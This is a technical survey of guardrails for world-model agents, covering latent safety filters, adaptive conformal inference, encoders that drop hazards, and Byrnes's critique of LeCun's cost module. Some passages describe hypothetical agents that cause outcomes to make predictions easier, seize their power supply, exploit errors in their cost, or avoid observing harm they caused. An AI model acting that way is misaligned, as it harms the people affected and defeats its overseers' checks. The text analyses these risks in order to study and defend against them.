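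The stable model is accurate, so an accuracy check would find nothing wrong, but more people default than would have without it. A model that predicts 90% causes 80% of applicants to default and has a lower performative risk, with an average squared error of 0.170 compared with 0.179 for the stable model. Outcomes become easier to predict as they get closer to certain, so an agent rewarded for accurate predictions would have a slight incentive to cause more defaults.

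Retraining settles in this way if a small change in the model has a small enough effect on the data and the loss function meets certain conditions. Perdomo and colleagues prove that if any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that even when a model strongly influences the data, suitably adjusted retraining converges to the direction of a stable signal if the data contain one. A stable signal is roughly a pattern that persists whichever model is in use. Its direction may be enough to rank applicants by risk, but a guardrail with a fixed limit also needs an accurate estimate of the size of the risk.

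These results describe where retraining ends up, but a guardrail has to work from the first round, when the bank's prediction was five percentage points too low. The original theory also assumes that using the same model twice produces the same data, but people who have dealt with an agent before may react differently the next time. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes an extension in which inaccurate predictions reduce people's trust in the model and so change its later influence.

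### A car that moves faster than its model expects

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal tested what latent safety filters do when the world model is wrong. They trained a model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a "slippery" zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. They compared their filter with three older ones: the original latent safety filter, UNISafe, which treats high ensemble disagreement as a failure, and ACoFi, which adjusts its threshold during use. In the run they describe, the car entered the zone at step 10, and the older filters let it hit an obstacle.

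UNISafe's disagreement score hardly changed when the car sped up and stayed below the threshold until the collision. Maps of the score showed no noticeable difference between the inside and outside of the zone. All the networks had been trained on data from a slower car, so they made the same wrong prediction. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports a similar failure in a driving simulator, where the model's imagined futures lost track of obstacles. Ensemble disagreement detected those obstacles no better than guessing, with a score of 0.52.

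ACoFi failed for a different reason. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, designed it to check its own safety estimates after every action. Before the robot acts, a learned critic estimates how safe the action is, which gives a number Q. After the robot has acted, the filter uses the new observation to compute a revised estimate R. The score is

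max{Q − R, 0}

so it is positive only if the action turned out less safe than expected. Large scores raise the value that the next proposed action needs to pass the filter.

Q and R both depend on the same learned estimate of what is safe. Suppose Q was 2.0, and the car then moved further than expected to a position where R is 2.1. The score is zero, but both estimates assume that the car will keep its old speed, and at its real speed the value might be −0.5. In Cao and Bansal's run, the score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the zone, because the filter's estimates indicated that the car was getting safer.

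ACoFi had done well in its designers' tests. In runs of about 600 steps, with a simulated car's speed varied at random, ACoFi reduced the number of unsafe steps per run from 3.8 with a fixed threshold to 2.0. In a harder driving task with 1,000 steps per run, ACoFi's strictest setting reduced it from 140 to 20. The car reached 0.8 goals per run at that setting, compared with 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 5.9 with no filter.

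However, Huriot and colleagues counted a step as unsafe when the learned value function rated it unsafe, so their measure can't detect errors in the value function itself. Their random disturbances also varied around the speed used in training, whereas the slippery zone always makes the car faster. They justify their method by assuming that errors in the learned value coincide with changes in real safety, and they claim only a "soft safety guarantee". That assumption fails for the car in the slippery zone, though a single illustrated run can't show how common such cases are.

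### Widening the set of possible states

The filter that Cao and Bansal propose measures the world model's error directly. At each step it does the following:

1. The encoder infers the current latent state from the latest observation.
2. The filter measures the distance between this state and the one that the world model predicted.
3. It uses the recent distances to choose a radius, and draws an uncertainty set of that radius around the next predicted state.
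4. It searches the set for the state with the lowest safety value.
5. If that value is at or below the threshold, the backup policy takes over.

When the car entered the slippery zone, the distance between prediction and observation rose sharply. The uncertainty set grew until it contained states with a low safety value, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

The radius comes from adaptive conformal inference, which ACoFi also uses for its threshold. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced it for data that are not exchangeable. The conformal calibration described earlier sets a threshold once, and the adaptive version moves it after every observation. A miss is a step on which the actual error was larger than the radius. The next radius is the 1 − αₜ quantile of the past errors, so at αₜ = 0.2 it is larger than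 about 80% of them. After each step, αₜ changes by the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

where missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate and λ is the step size.

Cao and Bansal use α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, so αₜ falls by 0.04 after a miss and rises by 0.01 after any other step. Four steps without a miss offset one miss, which keeps the long-run miss rate near one in five. Five misses in a row lower αₜ from 0.2 to 0, and the radius then grows to its maximum. The filter also starts at the maximum radius because it has no errors to learn from yet.

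The set allows for errors in the car's position after the next step. But the safety value of each state in the set still comes from the old model, so the filter doesn't estimate how the error will grow while the car steers away. If a car moves 1.5 m per step and its model predicts 1 m, the error is 0.5 m after one step and 5 m after ten. A wider set makes the filter intervene earlier. In this run that was early enough, but the method doesn't guarantee that it always will be.

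### Tests with a vase and a tomato

In a second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The world model learned from 3,000 recordings, of which 1,286 ended in failure. The model made mistakes even under training conditions, and in one run the original filter intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover. Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures under these conditions, with a similar success rate.

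The researchers then created a mismatch in two ways. They changed the time covered by one prediction step from 0.1 seconds to 0.05 or 0.2, and they delayed the observations by two or four steps. UNISafe now had the fewest failures, but it often left the task unfinished. Its score, which had missed the slippery zone, was too sensitive for the arm. UNISafe classified many states as unfamiliar and kept triggering the backup policy until the arm stalled. The researchers suspect that its networks' predictions conflict more often in a task with so many kinds of contact.

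Cao and Bansal's own filter had the highest success rate under the mismatch and far fewer failures than ACoFi or the original filter. It also left more runs unfinished than before. It moved the arm back to a recoverable state, but nobody had trained the task controller to resume from there. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished run is less serious than a failure, because the arm can try again after stalling but can't undo toppling a vase. By that standard, UNISafe's success rate understates its performance.

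A real robot arm had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. The researchers collected 20 successful and 20 failing throws in each of three conditions, then replayed every throw with each of the four filters, for 480 runs in total. In the first condition, the throws resembled the training data, and every filter rescued a significant number of the failing ones.

In the second, the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan. ACoFi and the original filter prevented few of these failures, while UNISafe and the new filter still prevented many. UNISafe reacted because a sudden jerk is unlike the actions in its recordings.

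In the third condition, the observations arrived ten steps late, or two thirds of a second on this arm. The best older filter rescued half as many throws as the new one. An old image looks normal, and in the run the researchers describe, UNISafe's score never crossed its threshold. The distance between prediction and observation stayed high throughout that run and rose sharply as the dustpan tipped.

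These comparisons are rough because each filter faced only 20 failing throws per condition. The replayed actions also didn't respond to the filter, so UNISafe could not stall as it had in the simulation. The new filter took about 40 ms per step, more than twice as long as the others but within the arm's limit of about 67 ms.

### What a long-run average allows

Gibbs and Candès prove that, whatever the data, the average miss rate over T steps differs from the target by at most

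(max{α, 1 − α} + λ) / (λT)

With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, this limit is (0.8 + 0.05)/(0.05 × T) = 17/T. After 100 steps it is 0.17, so the theorem allows an average miss rate of up to 0.2 + 0.17, or 37%. After 1,000 steps it allows up to 21.7%. For the first 21 steps the allowed rate is above 100%, so the theorem does not constrain the miss rate.

The proof adds up all the updates to αₜ, which gives

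average miss rate − α = (α₁ − αT₊₁) / (λT)

where α₁ is the starting value and αT₊₁ is the value after T steps. If αₜ falls below 0, the radius becomes infinite and misses stop, so αₜ rises again. If it goes above 1, every step is a miss and it falls. It therefore stays between −λ and 1 + λ. The 17 comes from the upper end of this range, where the filter has been too cautious. For too many misses only the lower end matters, and it gives (0.2 + 0.05)/(0.05 × T) = 5/T. The excess after 100 steps is then at most 0.05, so the danger of too many misses is smaller than the published limit suggests.

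That calculation assumes that the radius can grow without limit. Cao and Bansal cap it because a very large set would include latent states that make no physical sense. They choose the cap from calibration recordings, and their theorem includes an allowance for it of 0.1 in the simulated arm task and 0.25 on the real arm. After 100 steps on the real arm, which take less than seven seconds, the theorem's upper bound on misses is 0.2 + 0.25 + 0.17 = 62% of steps, and this bound holds with a probability of only 75%. With 5/T in place of 17/T, the bound is 50%.

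With the cap, the theorem holds only if the new run is exchangeable with the calibration recordings, an assumption the adaptive method was meant to avoid. If the world has changed so much that most errors exceed the cap, the radius can't grow to match them and the guarantee no longer applies.

A miss means only that the prediction was further off than the filter allowed for, so it usually does no harm. Even 200 misses break nothing if the arm is moving through empty space. But the guarantee counts every miss equally, so a filter whose only miss in 1,000 steps comes when the arm knocks over the vase has a miss rate of 0.1%, far better than its 20% target. Long-run averages suit small, frequent harms, such as late deliveries, where good results later can make up for bad ones.

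Later methods improve on this only partly. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) derives limits for shorter periods, but these translate into limits on the miss rate only if that rate changes smoothly with the threshold. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) describes a method that adapts faster, but its guarantee still applies to the long run.

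Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* that controlling the average tightly also has a drawback if the data turn out to be stable. With a constant step size, the threshold never settles, so the chance of a miss at the next step keeps swinging around the target. They prove that a method can avoid this extra error if the permitted gap between the average and the target shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, but not if the gap must shrink much faster, as it does under the 17/T limit.

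Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their filter is reactive and doesn't formally guarantee safety. They add that the filter can violate the theorem's assumption, because when it intervenes, the arm makes recovery movements that may not be in the calibration recordings. As in the bank's case, but on a smaller scale, acting on a prediction changes the data. Huriot and colleagues found a similar problem in the harder driving task. Their filter was likely to take the car to different states than the controller that had produced the training data, and the learned safety values were wrong at some of those states.

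### Updating the model during use

The other repair is to correct the model itself. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, does this for the type of world model he favours. Its agent, like the one in LeCun's proposal, replans after every few actions. Before each new plan, it makes one small adjustment to a few layers of the encoder and the dynamics model to reduce the prediction error on the five most recent observed changes. The agent discards these adjustments at the end of each episode.

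The table shows success rates in a simulated maze with a planner that improves its actions step by step. Both updated versions also adjust the last layer of the encoder.

| Change since training | Frozen model | Updating the last layer of the dynamics model | Updating the first layer of the dynamics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 83% | 84% |
| Agent has one fifth of the mass | 77% | 80% | 82% |
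| Agent slows down much faster | 77% | 77% | 79% |
| New maze layouts | 53% | 66% | 79% |

Each figure is an average over three sets of 50 episodes, and the sets often differed by several percentage points. The small gains under changed physics could therefore be chance, but the gain on new mazes is clear. On a block-pushing task, a model trained on 1,000 recordings of one shape succeeded 28% of the time when frozen and 61% with updating. A frozen model trained on sixteen times as many recordings succeeded 44% of the time. In a separate comparison of several world models, updating added at most 0.03 seconds to each round of planning.

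The frozen model already did well when the physics changed, which is the closest of these tests to the slippery zone. Wang and colleagues suggest that it inferred the new physics from the last three images. If so, a model that learns from recordings with many different speeds and remembers its recent observations might cope with a slippery zone without any update. Updating helped only modestly when the block or the fixed reference shape turned red, probably because the model used colour to tell them apart. Updating also can't supply features that were absent from the training data.

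None of these tests included a hazard. The agent has to act before it can learn from the result, so the first correction may come after an irreversible harm. It also learns only from actions it takes, so a car that never brakes hard gets no data on how its brakes perform on a wet road. Testing the brakes gently at the start of the trip would help, and a general agent could likewise try some actions on a small scale first.

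Updating can also make an accurate model worse. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, 2026) uses large mismatches between prediction and observation to reject faulty sensor readings. If a camera fails, it is sensible for a filter to become more cautious, but an agent that trains its model on the bad images makes its predictions worse. Updating the encoder can also change what the latent values represent, so a fixed cost computed from them may no longer measure what it was designed to measure. If the agent itself caused the change, updating works like the bank's retraining, but faster, and the model may become accurate about a situation that the agent has made worse.

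### Changes that a general agent could notice in time

These repairs prevent a harm only if the agent observes the error, adapts its filter or model, and carries out its backup policy before the harm becomes unavoidable. The real arm gets a new observation 15 times a second, so the five misses that bring its filter to full caution take a third of a second.

Economic data arrive more slowly. Gibbs and Candès tested their method on the daily volatility of stock prices, with a target miss rate of 10%. A fixed threshold failed for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one kept the miss rate close to its target. However, they measured this rate over two-year periods, and an investor can lose everything in a week. With their step size of 0.005, αₜ falls by 0.0045 after each miss, so it would take 23 misses in a row, about a month of trading, to bring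 αₜ from 0.1 to below zero.

A general agent would get feedback on some of its actions at least as fast as the robot does. If a software company changes a command, the next call returns an error. If the agent saves a file to the wrong place, it can look for the file and find it missing. Fast feedback also makes slow changes manageable. If a catalyst in a chemical plant weakened over months, temperature predictions would be slightly wrong every hour, so engineers could see the trend long before it became dangerous.

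Changes are hardest to notice when their effects take months to appear. Suppose the agent in the earlier company correspondence example adopts a new style and answers 100 customers a day. If customers who dislike the style leave after six months, the agent will have sent about 18,000 answers before the first one leaves. Adaptive conformal inference can't work as designed here, because it requires the outcome of each step to update before the next.

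The agent could use earlier signs that customers will leave, such as complaints. But the data linking complaints to departures comes from past customers and may be out of date too. The agent's behaviour might also weaken that link, for example if it learned to calm people down without solving their problems. Complaints would then fall while just as many customers left.

*Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) studies how to detect changes in a data stream that the predictions themselves cause. The company could also test whether the new style drives customers away by keeping the old style for a random half of them and comparing how many leave from each group. This would still take six months. Trying the new style on only a tenth of customers would take just as long, but about 1,800 answers in that style would have gone out by then instead of 18,000.

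## Hazards that the representation or the cost leaves out

The repairs for a stale model compare its predictions with what the agent then observes. Some hazards never show up in that comparison, so better prediction does not prevent them. If the encoder drops an obstacle from the latent state, the world model can predict every latent state correctly until the robot hits the obstacle. And if the guardrail cost has no term for a harm, an agent can predict the harm correctly and still cause it.

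### Same latent state, same verdict

A latent safety filter judges a proposed action using the latent state, so if the encoder maps two different situations to the same latent state, the filter has to give the same verdict on the same action in both. Suppose a ball is rolling along a corridor, and a block stands in its way in one situation but not in the other. Pushing the ball forward is hazardous only when the block is there, so giving the same verdict in both situations means being wrong in one. Mootz and colleagues point out that this problem applies to everything computed from latent states, including safety values, barrier functions and monitors of the model's error. It also applies to a guardrail cost computed from latent states.

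The remedy depends on where the information was lost. A second encoder reading the same image can pick up the block if the first one dropped it, but no encoder can recover a block that was outside the camera's view.

Recordings rarely contain two identical latent states, because camera images always differ slightly. Mootz and colleagues therefore group similar latent states and similar actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe transitions (recorded actions that turned out safe) whose cell contains at least one hazard.

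Suppose the recordings contain 1,000 safe transitions, and 300 of them share a cell with a hazard. A filter that gives one verdict per cell and misses no recorded hazard must refuse those 300, or 30% of the safe transitions. It can allow the other 700, because their cells contain no hazards. The general proof uses the same count with variables instead of numbers.

The overlap depends on cell size, because a single hazard makes its whole cell count as unsafe. A trained classifier can also label points within a cell differently, so it may refuse far fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests. The measure is more useful for comparing encoders at the same cell size than for predicting how often a particular filter will refuse.

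### Three ways to use safety labels

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated U-shaped maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal. In each episode, a block is placed at random in the maze. The block appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. An action consists of five pushes, and it counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

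The designs differ in how they use the labels that mark each action as safe or hazardous:

- **Planner latent:** The world model learns without labels, and a classifier learns to recognise hazards from its latent states.
- **Jointly trained latent:** The world model learns to predict the labels along with the next latent state.
- **Safety latent:** A separate encoder learns from the labels alone, and the world model stays as it was.

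The researchers calibrated a filter on each to accept 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other.

| | Planner latent | Jointly trained latent | Safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards caused by the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
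| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Scene pairs told apart | 0% | 10% | 86% |

All three filters met the calibration target, but the filter on the planner latent accepted 15% of the hazards caused by the block. Hazards from the walls are more common and easier to recognise, so they keep the overall rate of accepted hazards low. A guardrail for a general agent could likewise meet its overall target while missing many harms of one rare kind.

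The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. The safety encoder is a convolutional network that outputs 20 numbers, while the other two are transformers that output 192, so some of the difference may come from the type of network. The quality of the classifier matters too. A classifier that received the simulator's true state, including the position of the block, refused 26% of safe actions, while the classifier that used the safety latent refused 16%.

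With the filter that used the safety latent, the planner reached 72% of reachable goals, the same as with no filter, and collisions fell from 48% of all episodes to about 7%. The filters that used the planner latent and the jointly trained latent reduced collisions further, to 4% and 1%, but the planner then reached only 39% and 32% of reachable goals. These two filters prevented more collisions largely because they left the ball stuck in over 60% of the episodes with a reachable goal.

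### Hazards that the camera barely shows

A second encoder can't help if the sensors miss the hazard. Kim and colleagues, who ran the rice-pouring test described earlier, also had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter had to lift the pan before the wax's average temperature passed 72°C. With both an infrared and an ordinary camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the ordinary camera alone, it left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20.

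Kim and colleagues propose a way to find such gaps before the robot runs. If Y records whether the state is safe and X is the image, the information that the image gives about safety is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about safety before seeing the image and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing by H(Y) gives the share of the uncertainty that the image removes. They estimated it at 22% for the ordinary camera and 80% for the infrared one. Accuracy made the ordinary camera look much better, since a classifier using its images was right 87% of the time, compared with 97% for infrared. If 90% of states are safe, a classifier that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time without using the image at all.

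They then trained a world model that received only ordinary images but had to predict the infrared ones as well. Its filter learned to respond to overheating by lifting the pan, which it did in all 20 trials. But the images contained no more information about temperature than before, so the filter could not detect when to intervene and did so at widely varying temperatures, often much too early.

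The camera in the rice test could show a spill but not whether the bottle was full. Before calibration, the model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor in the gripper, it did so for only one such movement. After calibration, the sensor didn't change the spill rate, but it let the robot pour from an empty bottle 60% of the time instead of 18%. Calibration compensated for the missing measurement by making the filter more restrictive, and the sensor removed much of the need for that restriction. An agent that reads a company's emails has the same kind of gap if customers complain by phone.

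### Correct predictions without the unstable part

An encoder can also drop information that its sensors do provide. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) studies systems with unstable modes, which are deviations that grow unless a controller corrects them, such as the tilt of a pole balanced on a moving cart. It examines a standard way of training a JEPA, in which the model learns to predict the next latent state while a rule called SIGReg keeps the latent states spread out in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Without such a rule, the encoder could make prediction trivial by giving every image the same numbers.

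Suppose two numbers describe a system. Without intervention, one grows by 20% at every step and the other halves. If the encoder stores only the one that halves, the world model can predict every latent state without error and the latent states can still follow the required distribution, which satisfies the training objective. But a deviation of 1 cm in the missing number grows to 38 cm in 20 steps, and the filter in the previous section that compared predictions with observations would measure zero error throughout.

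For linear systems, Toso and colleagues prove that a controller with access only to latent states can stabilise the system only if those states preserve every mode that does not die out by itself. They also prove that the training objective can reach its minimum even when the latent states omit all the unstable modes. Minimising the loss therefore does not rule out this failure, though the proof does not show how often training produces it.

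In a simulated test with a pole on a cart, a feedback controller designed from the standard model failed in all ten trials. Two planners that searched over action sequences and kept replanning succeeded in 90% to 100% of trials with the same kind of model, so the encoder had kept some information about the pole. Search worked poorly with the standard models for a simulated two-legged walker, which moved forward an average of 0.06 or 0.66 m, depending on the version, compared with 14.43 m when the planner used the simulator itself.

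Their repair has a small network reconstruct the whole sequence of actions from the first and last latent states. If the encoder dropped something that the actions changed, different sequences could lead to the same latent states, and the network could not tell them apart. With this addition, the feedback controller succeeded in all ten cart trials, and the walker covered 9.15 m. They prove that, in the linear case, a perfect reconstruction preserves every direction in which the actions can move the state within the chosen number of steps.

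This repair preserves information about what the agent can change, but a hazard may be something it can't change. The planner's latent representation of the maze came from a world model trained with this repair, yet it still omitted the block, which the agent couldn't move by pushing.

Dropping information matters less if the missing deviation dies out by itself. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026), an earlier paper by two of the researchers behind the maze test, proves that a safety guarantee for the latent state can then carry over to the real system with an extra margin. If the missing deviation is unstable and can make the state arbitrarily unsafe, no such guarantee exists, and no monitor that reads latent states can detect the danger. In tests with a cart on a track, 29 of 30 encoders trained to preserve safety information had a usable estimated bound, compared with none of 29 trained the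 ordinary way. But 59 of the 60 encoders originally tested kept the cart on the track, so lacking a bound did not usually mean failure. The model's prediction error could not be used to tell which encoders had a bound.

### When training recovers the true variables

LeCun is also a co-author of a more encouraging result. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that an encoder can recover all the true variables of a world that meets certain conditions. LeJEPA is a training method that gives similar latent states to related observations, such as two nearby moments in a video, and uses SIGReg to keep the latent states Gaussian. The proof assumes that:

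- the true variables are independent of one another and each has a Gaussian distribution;
- that distribution stays the same over time;
- each variable's next value is a fixed fraction of its present value plus random noise; and
- the latent state contains as many numbers as the world has variables.

Suppose a variable's values at two nearby moments have a correlation of 0.9. A purely quadratic distortion of the variable has a correlation of 0.9² = 0.81, and a cubic one 0.9³ = 0.73. Training rewards high correlation between nearby latent states, so the best encoder contains no distortion. It recovers the true variables up to a rotation or reflection, so each latent number can be a mixture of several variables. Klindt and colleagues also prove that only the Gaussian distribution gives this guarantee in a broader class of worlds with independent variables and additive noise.

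This is consistent with the theorem about unstable modes. In the case the theorem covers, the latent state has fewer numbers than the system has variables, and an uncorrected deviation keeps growing, so its distribution changes over time. Klindt and colleagues also tested encoders with too few numbers. In a world with eight variables, such an encoder recovered roughly as many variables as it had numbers and lost the rest. Which variables an encoder keeps is still an open question, and an open-ended environment will always have more variables than the latent state has numbers.

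The guarantee weakens gradually when training is imperfect. If the true variables have a variance of 1, the average squared error of the latent state, after the best rotation, is at most

D + (ε + D)², with D = δ / (2ρ(1 − ρ))

where δ measures how far training is from the best achievable similarity, ε how far the latent states are from the required spread, and ρ is the correlation between nearby moments. With ρ = 0.9, δ = 0.018 and ε = 0.05, D is 0.1 and the limit is about 0.12. But this is an average over all situations. If all the error fell on the 1% of situations that are hazardous, the squared error there could be about 12, or 3.5 standard deviations.

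In a test with a simulated two-jointed arm, how well a linear function of the latent state predicted the joint angles depended heavily on how researchers collected the data. When they drew the arm's positions from a Gaussian distribution, the function explained 95% of the variance in the angles. When they used 10,000 episodes of the arm moving under a trained policy, with pairs of consecutive frames, it explained 71% of the variance for one joint and essentially none for the other. With frames eight steps apart, it explained 80% and 78%. In the other direction, the true angles never explained more than half of the variance in the latent states.

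The policy data broke several assumptions at once, so the test doesn't show which one mattered most. Klindt and colleagues recommend collecting data with something close to a random walk through all possible states. This is easy with a simulated arm, but the possible states of a chemical plant include accidents.

Even perfect recovery leaves a guardrail with the rotation to undo. Suppose the true variables are the temperature T and the flow rate F of a plant, both measured in standard deviations from normal, and the encoder outputs

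a = (T + F)/√2 and b = (F − T)/√2

A guardrail that refuses states where a is above 1.5 would allow T = 2.5 with F = −1, because a is only 1.06. It would refuse T = 0 with F = 2.5, where a is 1.77, even though the temperature is normal. The planner wouldn't have this problem, because rotation doesn't change the distance between a state and the goal. Klindt and colleagues prove that planning with costs based on this distance gives the same plan as planning on the true variables.

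Recovering the variables still makes the guardrail easier to build, because T equals (a − b)/√2. An engineer can find these two weights from two exact temperature readings in different states. With 200 latent numbers, 200 suitable readings would be enough, far fewer than a classifier would need if the encoder had distorted the variables. *DSReg* (2026) proposes a method for recovering each variable separately, up to its order and sign. The engineer would then only have to identify which number is the temperature and whether it rises or falls as the plant heats up.

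### Harms that are hard to label

A temperature limit is easy to specify as a guardrail, and failure labels in robotics are similarly concrete. Kim and colleagues counted the wax as overheated when its infrared image exceeded a set brightness, and the rice as spilled when more than five grains were visible. *AnySafe* counts a state as a failure if its latent state is similar enough to that of the user's example image.

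LeCun has proposed guardrails such as submission to humans and empathy, which have no such measurement. An image of a signed contract can't show whether the customer understood the terms or was deceived, because the harm depends on what happened before the signature. Submission to humans also needs a rule for whose instructions count when people disagree.

LeCun's 2022 paper suggests intrinsic costs that make the agent seek human company and praise, enjoy seeing people nearby happy and find their pain unpleasant. Steven Byrnes accepts in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this architecture might lead to a kind and controllable AI, but argues that nobody knows what to put in the cost module to achieve that.

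Byrnes's first objection concerns the other drives on LeCun's list. An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to take control of its power supply, in case people decide not to recharge it. Pain and curiosity create similar reasons. This is called instrumental convergence. Power and self-preservation help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals may seek them. Byrnes argues that removing these drives would not be enough, because the agent may need curiosity to learn and because even a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, gives it a reason to seek power. He also does not expect an agent to return good treatment unless it has a drive towards kindness.

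To examine the social drives, he had to fill in the details himself. In his version, people watch the robot's video and score each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether a nearby human is experiencing joy, is in pain or is praising the robot. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the scores, and the developers then freeze it and put it in the cost module.

Suppose the agent straps people to beds and gives them a constant supply of heroin. They are near the agent, seem happy, thank and praise it, and feel no pain, so the network might give this scene the best possible score. The example shows that the score can be wrong even if the agent predicts every consequence correctly, though Byrnes does not claim that the agent would necessarily act this way.

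The network also has to score situations unlike any that people labelled, and the critic has to estimate the cost of plans unlike any the agent has tried. Byrnes thinks the agent would tend to find the errors in both the scores and the estimates. For example, an agent that enjoys watching films of happy people might discover while editing one that a strange texture raises the score further. This resembles the model exploitation described earlier, except that the planner exploits errors in the cost, and the world model's prediction can be accurate.

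### The replies to Byrnes

One commenter objected that LeCun's cost module takes latent states as input rather than raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might help the network with new situations, but thought it would make labelling harder. If a person feels physically well but is psychologically distressed, the right label may depend on which of these the latent state represents, and the labellers would not know.

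Others suggested better sources for the cost, such as a model trained on large amounts of video to predict how a typical person would feel. Byrnes answered that a model that predicts the next frame can't be asked about feelings. Another commenter pointed out that a small classifier trained on a modest number of labelled examples could predict feelings from such a model's latent states. Byrnes said he had assumed developers would do something like this and that it was not the hard part.

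A more promising suggestion was to score outcomes by how people today would judge them if they were well informed and free from coercion. This deals with the heroin example, since most people would reject that future now, whatever they would say once in it. The commenter who proposed it conceded that an AI might understand this standard and still be hard to direct towards it. Someone would have to turn the standard into a cost that the agent minimises.

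Even when the cost module works as designed, an agent that is averse to seeing harm can lower its cost by arranging not to see it. For example, it could set events in motion and then avoid reports of the results.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a post that grew out of one commenter's replies, proposes changes to LeCun's architecture that might solve the problems Byrnes describes. (H-JEPA is the hierarchical version of a JEPA.) The post doesn't defend the 2022 design as it stood. This is consistent with Byrnes's view that it is easy to make LeCun's sketch less bad. But he thinks nobody has a cost that gives strong reason to believe the resulting AI would be safe.

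His argument is weaker against LeCun's programme as a whole, because it attacks an implementation that he had to guess from a few sentences. It also has little force against a guardrail on pressure in a chemical plant, where engineers can measure the harm itself. It applies most directly to guardrails such as empathy, for which every available label is only an indirect measure.

### A fixed cost over a changing latent space

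Byrnes also asked how the cost module can be immutable if the latent states it reads keep changing as the agent learns. The rotations in the theorem by Klindt and colleagues show why this could be serious. Suppose the first latent number is the plant's temperature and a frozen guardrail refuses states where it exceeds 1.5. The developers then retrain the encoder from scratch, and the first number now represents the flow rate. The new model predicts as well as the old one, and a planner that measures its distance to the goal performs as well as before. Good task results therefore don't reveal that the guardrail has stopped working.

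The change could also be gradual. Suppose each update rotates the latent space by 10 degrees in the same direction. After three updates, the temperature's weight in the first number has fallen to 87%, so a plant with a temperature of 1.7 and normal flow gives a reading of 1.47, which is below the limit. After nine updates, the reading doesn't depend on the temperature at all. Updates to an existing encoder won't necessarily rotate the latent space like this, but neither the prediction loss nor SIGReg would penalise the rotation.

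One commenter replied that nothing has to be strictly immutable, and that an immutable part is one that learns very slowly. Developers could slow the world model's learning too, so that the cost, the tools for interpreting latent states and people's understanding of the agent could keep up with it. The commenter suggested that the higher levels of the world model might change little over any five-year period. That would protect the guardrail's meaning, but the agent would also rely on an outdated model for longer.

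Developers could instead freeze the encoder and update only the part that predicts the next latent state. The guardrail would then keep its meaning, but the agent could never learn to represent a hazard that the encoder had left out. Alternatively, they could store labelled observations and refit the guardrail to them after every update. The cost itself would then no longer be immutable, because only the labels would stay fixed. Each refitted guardrail would need new tests and a new calibration, since conformal calibration assumes that the encoder and the scores were fixed beforehand.

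### What a separate safety encoder would need

A safety encoder like the one in the maze avoids this problem because it reads the camera image directly, so retraining the planner's world model doesn't change what the encoder's numbers mean.

However, it works as a filter on the next action, not as a guardrail cost on a whole plan. To judge what happens ten actions later, it would need an image of that future moment, and a JEPA does not produce images. Developers could train a second dynamics model to predict future safety latents, but a planner could exploit that model's own prediction errors.

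The simulator could produce labels automatically, but they would be harder to get outside one. The maze training data contained 96,000 labelled actions, about 16,000 of them hazards. Each label depended on what happened when the ball braked after the action, so a picture of the action's result was not enough. Mootz and colleagues did not test how few labels would have been enough, and a large pretrained encoder might need far fewer.

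If one in 1,000 actions by a general agent were harmful, collecting as many hazards would take 16 million actions. The customer service agent from the previous section, which answers 100 customers a day, would need over 400 years. A provider that pooled records from many companies could collect that many hazards in weeks if its agents took a million actions a day, but it would still have to wait months to find out which customers left. It would also have to decide whether a different follow-up could have kept those customers, which corresponds to the braking test.

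More labels of the same kinds would not help with a harm that none of them covers. The safety encoder is trained to compress camera images into 16 numbers that help predict contact with a wall or the block. Nothing in that training would make it keep information about a puddle on the floor, even if the camera showed the puddle clearly.

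## Fallback actions and limited operating conditions outside robotics

Robot designers can't list every hazard that an encoder might drop or a world model might mispredict. They therefore also rely on a backup policy and a limited operating domain, neither of which depends on knowing what went wrong. The limited domain keeps the robot to conditions in which its designers expect it to work.

### Why a backup policy can keep a robot safe

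Mootz and colleagues count a state as recoverable only if the backup policy, starting from that state, avoids failure and reaches a safe state within a fixed number of steps, where the robot can remain indefinitely. For a cart, the safe end states are those in which it stands still.

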